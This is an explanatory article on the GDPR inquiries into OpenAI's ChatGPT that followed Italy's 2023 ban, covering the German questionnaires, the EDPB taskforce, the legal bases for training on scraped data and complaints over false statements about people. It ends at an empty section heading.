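# European data-protection inquiries into ChatGPT after Italy's 2023 ban

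## Italy's order and the inquiries that followed

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the US company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by processing enormous quantities of text, including information about real people. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Within a month, authorities in Spain, France and several German states had opened inquiries or sent the company questions. The Dutch authority followed in June. All of them acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

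### The law behind the inquiries

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. This includes a date of birth, a newspaper's account of a trial and a forum post that a reader could trace to its writer. Information that anyone can find online is not exempt, and a false statement about a named person is still personal data. "Processing" is defined just as broadly and includes collecting, storing, using and deleting data.

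ChatGPT's data subjects include its users, who type information about themselves into it, and people who have never used it but whose names and details were on web pages that OpenAI collected for training. The GDPR protects both groups equally. Much of the difficulty in these cases arises because a company can show its users a notice when they sign up but has no similar opportunity to notify everyone else.

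The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to process the data. It also has to inform people and respond when they ask for access, correction or deletion. The authorities treated OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT, but they did not all name the same legal entity. Italy addressed its orders to OpenAI L.L.C., while *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) names OpenAI OpCo, LLC. That report comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities coordinate. The GDPR covers American companies such as OpenAI if they offer services to people in the EU. The data-protection commissioner of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate gave this reason for applying it to ChatGPT in an annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht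 zum Datenschutz 2023* (2024).

Article 58 of the GDPR lists an authority's powers in the order a case normally uses them. Paragraph 1 covers investigation. An authority can audit a controller, order it to hand over any information the authority needs, and demand access to data and premises. Paragraph 2 covers correction, from warnings and reprimands through orders to change a practice, up to a temporary or permanent ban on processing and a fine. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the 2023 inquiries stayed within paragraph 1, but Italy used its corrective powers under paragraph 2 on the first day.

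The Italian authority could act alone because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU. For companies that have one, the GDPR's one-stop-shop gives cross-border cases to a single lead authority, in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment. The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object, and if the disagreement persists, the EDPB settles it with a binding decision. Without an establishment, there is no lead authority. Hansen (2023), in *AI and Data Protection*, a lecture by the data-protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, concluded that every supervisory authority in the EU was therefore competent to investigate OpenAI, including every state authority in Germany, and none had to wait for another. The company could in principle face a different ruling in each country, and Hansen recommended joint questionnaires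 to help the authorities coordinate.

### The Italian orders

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the Garante issued order no. 112. The breach prompted the order, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, and it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists two further grounds for the order: some of what ChatGPT produced about people was inaccurate, and the service had no age check although OpenAI intended it for users over 13.

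The order was an emergency measure. The Garante normally decides as a panel of four, but its internal rules let the president act alone when a matter is urgent, and the panel then ratified the order on 8 April. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the order as a temporary limitation on processing. People usually call it a "ban" on ChatGPT, and it had that effect because OpenAI responded by switching the service off for users in Italy. The Garante had ordered a stop to the processing of personal data, without requiring internet providers to block a website.

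Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), order no. 114, records negotiations that began almost at once. OpenAI wrote on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its top managers spoke with the Garante's panel by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend it on nine conditions, the first seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April.

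Several of the nine conditions required OpenAI to inform people. It had to publish a notice on its website, addressed to both users and non-users, explaining how it used personal data to train its algorithms, and to place a link to its user notice where people would see it before registering. By 15 May it also had to run a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante, telling people that it had probably collected their data for training. Other conditions required OpenAI to give people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, an online tool for objecting to the use of their data, and another for having false statements about them corrected or, where correction was technically impossible, their data erased. Two conditions dealt with the age of users.

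The fifth condition required OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The Garante let the company choose between two alternatives: consent, or legitimate interests, which needs no consent but must be balanced against people's rights. The condition covered only users' data. For text scraped from the web, the order required notice and a right to object but prescribed no legal basis, so the largest question in the case was still unresolved when the service resumed.

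Order 114 suspended order 112, but did not withdraw it, from the moment OpenAI met the first seven conditions. The Garante expressly kept its investigation going and reserved the right to step in again if the measures fell short. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023.

### Spain, France and the Netherlands

Spain's authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), began by asking the EDPB in early April to take up ChatGPT. Catalan News' *Spain's data protection agency investigating ChatGPT creators OpenAI* (2023) reported that the agency wanted coordinated action at European level because the service could significantly affect people's rights. A spokesperson said the aim was harmonised action within the GDPR, according to *AEPD urges EDPB probe into ChatGPT*, a digest by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

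The AEPD, however, did not wait for the outcome. On 13 April it announced preliminary proceedings on its own initiative because OpenAI might have breached data-protection law. Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro (2023) call this a pre-investigation procedure in *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*. In Spain, such proceedings gather facts before the authority decides whether to open a case that can end in a penalty, so the announcement committed the AEPD to very little.

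Also on 13 April, France's Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL) announced a procedure to examine five complaints (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). One came from a member of parliament, Éric Bothorel, who alleged breaches of the GDPR, and another from the developer David Libeau. Anyone whose data a controller processes may complain to an authority, which must then look into the complaint to an appropriate extent and inform the complainant of the result. The CNIL therefore had to respond to each complainant about the issues they had raised, whereas Spain's AEPD could set the scope of its own inquiry.

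Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, opposed a block like Italy's and preferred rules that would keep new technology in line with French principles, Blocman reports. His opinion did not bind the CNIL, which is independent of the government.

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced on 7 June 2023 that it had written to OpenAI to ask for clarification, including about the use of personal data in training the system behind ChatGPT. By then the service had been running again in Italy for almost six weeks. The AP's letter was a request for information, like those German states had sent in April, whereas the Italian order had imposed a restriction before the facts were established.

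### The German questionnaires

In Germany, the states supervise private companies, each through its own independent commissioner. The commissioners coordinate in a standing conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, which since 2019 has had a working group on artificial intelligence, chaired by Rhineland-Palatinate. This group, called Taskforce KI, is separate from the European taskforce on ChatGPT. It drew up one set of questions, and the commissioners sent it to OpenAI in their own names. Rhineland-Palatinate wrote on 20 April 2023. Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein also sent theirs in April, and Baden-Württemberg stated on 24 April that it had requested information, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI* records.

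Although Italy had already acted, the data-protection commissioner of the German state of Thuringia wrote in TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 14 April, that the rule of law required getting information from OpenAI before judging. To form its own view, his office needed to know about the data sources, the algorithms and any transfer of data to third parties with commercial interests. This can be read as a mild criticism of the Garante, although the release describes the Italian order without comment.

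The first questionnaire had about 40 questions. The public could read it early, because someone filed a freedom-of-information request and Schleswig-Holstein's authority, the ULD, published the text on 19 April. According to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, a summary by a legal information service, the questions applied to the collection of personal data from publicly accessible sources, its use as training data, its storage, and the processing of users' own data. They therefore reached both users and people who had never used ChatGPT. Stirböck (2024), in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, a written question by a member of the Hessian parliament, lists the eight headings:

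1. Principles of data processing. The authorities asked how ChatGPT complies with the general rules in Article 5 of the GDPR, among them accuracy, limits on purpose and the duty to collect no more than necessary. They also wanted to know how long OpenAI stores personal data.
2. Lawfulness. Here OpenAI had to name the legal bases on which it relied.
3. Rights of data subjects, and transparency. The questions concerned how people learn what OpenAI does with their data, and how they can exercise their rights.
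4. Data security, and data protection by design and by default. The last two phrases come from Article 25, under which a controller has to build safeguards into a system from the start and choose default settings that use as little personal data as possible.
5. Data protection impact assessment. This is a written analysis of risks and countermeasures, which Article 35 requires before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Hansen told reporters that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had done one, as The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* reported.
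6. Special protection of children and young people.
7. Transfers of data outside the European Union.
8. Use by other services or companies. Microsoft, SAP and others were building OpenAI's models into their own products, so data could travel further than ChatGPT itself.

The law on the seventh subject changed during the inquiry. Since a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, European organisations had needed extra safeguards to use American services. On 10 July 2023 the European Commission adopted a decision that allows data transfers to US companies certified under a new framework. Rhineland-Palatinate's commissioner expected this decision to reach the court as well.

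The authorities set 11 June as the deadline, and OpenAI replied at the end of the month. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz called the answers cooperative and extensive but saw a need for more specific questions. ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024) stated more bluntly that the answers were not enough for a legal assessment, though they did give the authorities a basis for asking better questions.

In October 2023 the German authorities sent a second list, with 79 questions. The states had agreed on it among themselves, as they had with the first, but the trade press attributed it to one state. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023), for example, reported that Rhineland-Palatinate had issued the questions. The second list was nearly twice as long as the first but narrower. Much of it dealt with special-category data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation,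 which Article 9 protects more strictly. The other main focus was whether people could in practice access their data and have it corrected or deleted.

The ULD was also interested in what OpenAI did during training. It reasoned that measures taken at this stage could be especially revealing, because this is when a developer decides whether personal or otherwise sensitive data go into the training material at all. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2023), from a German law firm, reports that the authorities also wanted to find out whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data. A company that cannot tell which parts of its training text concern real people will have trouble filtering those parts out, and more trouble finding them again when someone asks for deletion.

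In June 2024, Oliver Stirböck, a Hessian member of parliament, asked his state government how it rated OpenAI's replies. The interior minister answered that only the Hessian commissioner could judge them, that the commissioner takes no instructions from the government, and that the government had no power to examine the company. The federal government had likewise referred members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to the independent authorities when they asked whether Germany could or should block ChatGPT as Italy had done.

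### The ChatGPT taskforce

The EDPB took up the Spanish request on 13 April 2023, the same day that the Spanish and French authorities announced their proceedings. Reuters reported that the board's members discussed the Italian order and decided to launch a taskforce for authorities to cooperate and share information on possible enforcement action. A source at one national authority told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies but that this would take time.

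The EDPB specified the taskforce's mandate only on 16 January 2024, nine months later. According to the EDPB report, the taskforce was to exchange information between authorities about their contacts with OpenAI and their ongoing enforcement, help them coordinate their public statements about those cases, and quickly list the issues on which they needed a common approach.

The taskforce had no decision-making powers, so it could not find an infringement, impose a fine, order OpenAI to produce a document or overrule a national authority that took a different approach. The EDPB itself can issue binding decisions, but chiefly to settle disputes between a lead authority and the others, and OpenAI had no lead authority in 2023. Each authority could therefore choose how far to follow what the taskforce agreed. The taskforce's report, published on 23 May 2024, accordingly contains preliminary views.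 In its announcement, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the EDPB stresses that these views do not prejudge the analysis each authority will make in its own investigation.

The taskforce's most practical product was a common questionnaire that the authorities could use as a basis for their exchanges with OpenAI, and several sent it to the company. Annexed to the taskforce's report, it fills five pages with what the Irish law firm Philip Lee describes as very detailed questions. *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, a report by the technology news site The Decoder, lists its topics as the legal basis for processing, transparency, security, retention periods and data subjects' rights. The questions overlap considerably with the German list, and Hansen presented a single set of headings for the German and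 European questions as early as August 2023. The shared text meant that OpenAI received fewer versions of the same question. Its legal force still came from each sending authority's own powers under Article 58(1), and each authority had to assess the answers for itself.

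## The legal basis for training on scraped personal data

OpenAI relied on legitimate interests to train on personal data, both in text it scraped from the web and in what users type and upload, according to the law firm Ashurst's summary, *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*. Scraped text raised the harder question, and there was a lot of it. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, reports that 99% of the data for pre-training, when a model learns from text in bulk, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI licensed the rest from third parties.

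### Why OpenAI did not rely on consent

Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed. The controller must be able to prove it, and the person can withdraw it at any time. To get consent for scraped text, OpenAI would have had to identify the people the pages mention, contact them and get a yes from each, since silence does not count. Kuru (2024), a legal analysis of ChatGPT's training, concludes that OpenAI could not in practice obtain these people's explicit consent or demonstrate that it had. Withdrawal would also be a problem, because a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model.

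Contract does not fit either, because it has to be with the data subject, and people who have never used ChatGPT have no contract with OpenAI. Three other legal bases cover legal obligations, the protection of someone's life and public tasks, none of which describes a commercial chatbot. Only legitimate interests remains, but the GDPR does not guarantee that one of its six legal bases will fit every activity, so ruling out the other five does not make this one valid.

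### The three-step test

A controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which the board adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), is the EU authorities' most detailed joint account of how these conditions apply to AI.

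A hypothetical case shows how the test works. In 2019 a woman writes on a public gardening forum that her neighbour, Peter Lang, has given up his allotment because he has multiple sclerosis. Two years later a scraper copies the page, and OpenAI trains a model on it.

OpenAI should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example that may qualify.

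Necessity is harder to establish. OpenAI has to show that the processing serves its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. A model may need millions of forum posts to learn how people write, but it does not need to learn that a particular man has a particular illness. If OpenAI could replace his name with an invented one before training without making the model less useful, it is difficult to see why it needed the real one. The EDPB suggests this kind of substitution as a safeguard and thinks it may suit language models particularly well. A developer could reply that a useful chatbot has to be able to identify famous people, and that no filter reliably distinguishes them from private individuals.

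The last step is to balance OpenAI's interest against Lang's. In OpenAI's favour, the forum was public, and the model may well never repeat this one sentence among so many. In Lang's favour, the information is sensitive and he has no relationship with OpenAI. People's reasonable expectations play a key role for the EDPB, and these depend partly on whether they know their data are online. Lang may never have seen the post, and few people in 2019 expected a gardening forum to become training material for a chatbot. A privacy policy on OpenAI's website would not be enough to change this, because the EDPB states that meeting the duty to inform people does not by itself make the processing expected. Lang has a right to object under Article 21, but he can use it only if he learns that OpenAI has processed his data.

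If the balancing test goes against OpenAI, the company can try to change the result by adding safeguards. These must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so deleting data that OpenAI already had to delete doesn't count.

### Special-category data

Even if OpenAI passes all three steps, that alone does not make its use of this post lawful, because a diagnosis is special-category data. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception in its second paragraph applies, and the controller needs that exception in addition to its legal basis under Article 6. The exceptions include explicit consent, which OpenAI cannot get for the reasons above, but not legitimate interests. The exception that seems to suit the web is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public".

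In this case the neighbour made the diagnosis public, so the exception does not apply. It might if Lang had written the post himself. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that it is important to establish whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Someone who believes he is writing to forty members of a patients' group has not obviously done that, even if a scraper can read the page. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) reports that the taskforce took the same position on ChatGPT, finding that public accessibility alone does not imply that the data subject manifestly made the data public.

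The 2023 judgment creates a larger problem for anyone who collects text in bulk. If a controller collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. Read literally, the judgment could mean that the sentence about Peter Lang makes it unlawful to process everything OpenAI scraped along with it. Kuru argues that Article 9 should apply to ChatGPT's training, and that the data people have manifestly made public appears limited. If that is right, legitimate interests cannot by itself support training on an unfiltered copy of the web, even if OpenAI passes the balancing test.

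### What the taskforce said about each stage

The taskforce split the processing into five stages in its May 2024 report: collecting training data, pre-processing it (including filtering), training, prompts and outputs, and training on prompts. It assessed the lawfulness of the first three stages together.

The taskforce suggested that OpenAI define precise collection criteria and exclude certain categories of data and certain sources, such as public social media profiles. It said OpenAI should delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. For special-category data, it wanted filters both during and after collection, The Decoder reports. The taskforce accepted that nobody could examine so much data case by case, but it did not excuse OpenAI on that ground. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, points out that OpenAI bears the burden of proving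 that its measures work.

OpenAI had described some similar measures to the Garante. According to Chiara, it said it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data, avoided the dark web and used Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services to remove personal information. It had also instructed outside contractors to keep personal data out of the sets used for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training. These are the right kinds of measure by the taskforce's standard, but describing them does not show how much personal data they miss.

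ChatGPT also receives personal data through prompts, for example when a user asks it to write a get-well card for Peter Lang and mentions his illness. The taskforce's view was that OpenAI cannot pass responsibility for this data to users through a clause in its terms. People will enter personal data into a chatbot that is open to the public, and the company has to plan for that. The taskforce discussed outputs mainly in connection with errors about people, which fall under the GDPR's accuracy principle.

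If OpenAI then trains on the prompt, it again relies on legitimate interests. It is in a better position than with scraped text because it can address its users directly and lets them opt out. The taskforce held that OpenAI must tell users it may train on their prompts, and that doing so counts when its interests are weighed against theirs. But telling the user doesn't help Lang, who is mentioned in the prompt but didn't write it.

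The taskforce did not decide whether legitimate interests covers OpenAI's scraping. It said adequate safeguards can reduce the impact on people and so shift the balance in the controller's favour, but it did not say whether OpenAI's safeguards had done so. It accepted that the Article 9 exception for manifestly public data could apply in principle, but did not estimate how much of a scraped data set the exception would cover. It left these questions to the national investigations, which were still open.

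Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on privacy and AI, called this the elephant in the room. In *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*, a news article on the taskforce's report, she argued that the EDPB had to either say that legitimate interests works differently for companies that scrape, and explain why, or make them comply with the existing test. She also criticised the treatment of Article 14(5)(b), which excuses a controller from informing people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. The controller must then protect them in other ways, including by making the information public, and she objected that OpenAI's training data are not public. This objection is weaker than her first, because the provision requires a public notice about the processing, not publication of the data.

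The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers saw the same passages as a deliberate choice by the EDPB to give AI companies a way to comply, when it could have declared that scraping has no adequate legal basis. Philip Lee also found the report more accepting than many people had expected. Jarovsky is right that the central question went unanswered, but the taskforce had no power to settle it.

### The Garante's finding

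In its decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante made a narrower formal finding on OpenAI's legal basis. According to Chiara, it held that the impact assessment and legitimate-interests assessment OpenAI had submitted did not prove that the company had identified its legal basis by the day it released ChatGPT. The privacy notice did not mention legitimate interests, which made it harder for people to use their right to object. The Garante therefore found that OpenAI had breached Article 6 together with Article 5(2), which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

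The Garante treated ChatGPT's public release as the relevant date because it considered that the GDPR began to apply to OpenAI then, although much of the training took place earlier.

The Garante found that OpenAI had not worked out and recorded its legal basis for training in time. That breaks the law even if a company has a good argument for legitimate interests. The Garante did not decide whether OpenAI had such an argument, and sent that question to the DPC, OpenAI's lead authority since February 2024. A court annulled the Garante's decision on grounds of jurisdiction in March 2026, so its finding against OpenAI no longer stands.

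### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The legal basis for training matters less if the finished model holds no personal data. OpenAI would then need no legal basis to keep the model, and nobody could demand that their data be deleted from it.

Hamburg's data-protection authority took this view in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*. Before training, software cuts every text into fragments called tokens and turns them into numbers. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of parameters that govern how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The authority argued that how often "ller" follows "Mü" is information about language, not about Mia Müller. It also argued that tokens and the relations between them do not serve to point to a particular person or that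 person's property, unlike the identifiers the Court of Justice had dealt with, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers.

Researchers have got models to reproduce training text, including text about real people. The Hamburg authority replied to this objection that a match can be a coincidence, and that checking it requires access to the training data. Extracting text this way also takes expertise, time and money, and under the Court's case law, information does not count as personal data if identifying the person would take disproportionate effort.

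The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and that people's rights of access, correction and deletion apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. It also concluded that training must comply with the GDPR, but that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. On this view, OpenAI could keep running ChatGPT with the same model even if its training on scraped data were found unlawful.

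Five months later the EDPB declined to follow Hamburg. It said in its opinion that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If ordinary questions about Peter Lang brought up his diagnosis from the training data, the model would not count as anonymous, and Hamburg's reply about difficult attacks would not apply because no attack would be involved.

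The EDPB agrees with the Hamburg data protection authority that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using a model later, but only where the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data. Otherwise, unlawful training may affect the lawfulness of the same company's later use of the model, depending on the circumstances. The EDPB says another company that deploys the model should make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully, and look in particular at whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

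The opinion also adds to the list of safeguards for scraping. A developer can leave a reasonable time between collecting a data set and using it, so that people can exercise their rights, or offer an unconditional opt-out. It can also avoid sites whose owners object to scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages not to visit. But the EDPB expressly left Article 9 out of its analysis, apart from recalling the Court's rulings, so the hardest part of the Peter Lang example remains unresolved. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird write that organisations welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests can be a legal basis, but had hoped for more practical solutions.

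### Guidance, rulings and proposals since 2025

The French authority, the CNIL, gave developers more concrete guidance in June 2025. The CNIL accepts that legitimate interests can cover AI training on scraped data, provided the developer sets its collection criteria in advance, removes data it does not need and excludes sites that block scraping.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a similar view of legitimate interests in a case about Meta, which planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. On 23 May 2025 the court refused an injunction sought by a consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, finding on a summary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It also held that the prohibition in Article 9 does not automatically protect third parties who appear in other people's posts. They first have to ask for their data to be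 removed, which requires knowing about the post. The ruling is of limited use to OpenAI because it came in interim proceedings and because Meta had informed its own users beforehand and let them object, which a company that scrapes strangers' posts cannot easily do.

The EU may also change the law. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its "digital omnibus", a package of proposed amendments to EU digital rules. The package would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says would make legitimate interests an explicit basis for developing and operating AI systems, subject to safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both this change and a further exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special-category data that turn up incidentally in training data.

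The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported Article 88c in February 2026 on condition that it came with safeguards, but by April the member states explicitly opposed it, Agence Europe (2026) reported. On 21 October the member states adopted a negotiating position that includes the article as Article 88bis. It would allow companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes this as writing a common but legally disputed practice into law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The member states also want new safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital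 Omnibus*.

How much Article 88bis would change is in dispute. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail, and its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation". The group also argues that the Council's reference to the right to object is no real safeguard, because that right already applies. It is correct about the right to object, but its broader reading is less certain, because Rudl reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. If the article's conditions still applied in full, an authority could ask whether OpenAI needed Peter Lang's name.

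The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its members still disagreed widely in October (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). It can begin negotiating with the Council only once it has a position. In the meantime, the three-step test and Article 9 apply unchanged.

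## Accuracy, correction and the protection of children

Even with a valid legal basis for training, OpenAI can break the GDPR if ChatGPT gives false information about people. Several complaints against the company came from people who asked the chatbot about themselves and got invented answers.

### How ChatGPT produces false statements about people

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the text.

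Suppose a user asks when a little-known person was born. In the training text, a date almost always follows the words "was born on", so the model gives nearly all the probability to dates. If the training text mentioned this person's birthday hundreds of times, one date will stand out. If it never did, the probability spreads over many dates, and even the most likely may have only a 1% probability. The software still picks an exact date and puts it in a fluent sentence, so the user can't tell from the wording whether the training text supports it.

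Developers can reduce such errors by training a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or by letting it search the web before it answers. Neither method guarantees a true answer, because the model still generates the final text in the same way.

### The accuracy principle and the rights to correction and erasure

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase without delay any data that are inaccurate, given the purposes for which it processes them. Much of the argument about ChatGPT is therefore about what OpenAI could reasonably have done, and whether the purpose of a chatbot is to supply facts at all.

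People also have the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected under Article 16. Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing by the controller, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. If ChatGPT gave someone's birthday incorrectly, correction would mean that it gave the right date, while erasure would mean that it gave no date. A person may first need to use the right of access in Article 15 to get a copy of the data and any available information about where the data came from. The controller normally has a month to respond to any of these requests.

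### Libeau's complaint in France

David Libeau, a French developer, asked ChatGPT about himself in spring 2023 and found personal information in the answer. When he asked for more, it invented websites and online events that he had supposedly created or organised, according to his complaint to the CNIL, which Editorji's *AI bot ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* quotes. Zoe Vilain of the campaign group Janus International had complained earlier that OpenAI did not ask her to consent to any terms or privacy policy when she signed up. OpenAI could resolve Vilain's objection by changing a web page, but Libeau's was about how the model works.

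In *ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR*, a post on his own blog, Libeau argued that if AI is too opaque for developers to build in the features he called for, they did not design it with privacy in mind. A reader replied that the law was at fault. The reader wrote that training data are spread across all of a model's parameters and that the source of any answer is the entire training set, so a list of sources would be very long and of little use. The reader also pointed out that names are not unique. This makes corrections difficult in practice, because a filter on a common name would affect everyone who shares it.

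### The noyb complaint in Austria

On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him, and he had asked OpenAI to correct or erase it.

OpenAI refused, saying that it could not correct the data, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). It could filter answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI had some reason to hesitate, because the public has an interest in reading about a prominent campaigner. noyb proposed a less drastic alternative, that ChatGPT tell users it did not have the date.

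The complaint also said that when Schrems requested his data, OpenAI told him nothing about what it processed, where the data came from or who received them, according to noyb. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have some idea of its sources. This is a more modest demand than tracing one answer to one web page, and harder for OpenAI to refuse on technical grounds. noyb asked the DSB to investigate, order OpenAI to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

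On 23 May 2024 the DSB began trying to settle noyb's complaint over a date of birth through conciliation. It announced that if this failed it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI now had its main establishment. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request on 22 June, but noyb still considered the reply incomplete. In July the DSB gave noyb two weeks to challenge a settlement, and noyb objected to both procedure and substance. On 6 September the DSB concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's DPC on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb had filed it. In December 2025 noyb still listed the case as pending and had recorded no further step.

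### The taskforce on accuracy and fairness

In CNIL slides from June 2023, Vallet (2023) noted that OpenAI had told the Garante it could not correct data inside the model. Vallet left open whether a false output about a person breaches the GDPR. The ChatGPT taskforce partly answered this question in its May 2024 report.

The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it thought users were likely to take what ChatGPT writes about people as fact, whether or not it is true. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* quotes the passage. OpenAI therefore has to tell users how ChatGPT generates text and warn them explicitly that the text may be biased or made up.

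Such warnings help users avoid misreading the output, but the taskforce considered them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). A warning makes a careful user less likely to believe a false birthday, but it doesn't correct the birthday or reach anyone the user tells.

The taskforce's remarks on fairness support the same conclusion. Under Article 5(1)(a), a controller may not process data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce concluded that controllers should not transfer the risks of their business to data subjects. It applied this to the personal data that users type into ChatGPT.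 The same reasoning fits false outputs, because a company that relies on a disclaimer leaves the person it misdescribes to bear the damage.

The taskforce observed that when the system's complexity makes correction unfeasible, OpenAI suggests erasure instead. It called for people to be able to exercise their rights easily and for OpenAI to improve how it handles requests. Global Relay infers that people cannot get false information about themselves corrected, but can stop ChatGPT from generating it. But OpenAI refused Schrems's requests for both correction and erasure.

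The taskforce also stated that controllers cannot use technical impossibility to justify non-compliance, because the GDPR requires them to build in data protection when they choose how to process data. The Decoder thought this could have far-reaching consequences for models already trained. The Garante had been more lenient in April 2023, when it let OpenAI erase data it could not technically correct. The taskforce did not explain how its stricter position fits with a duty to take only "reasonable" steps.

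### Whether a prediction can be inaccurate data

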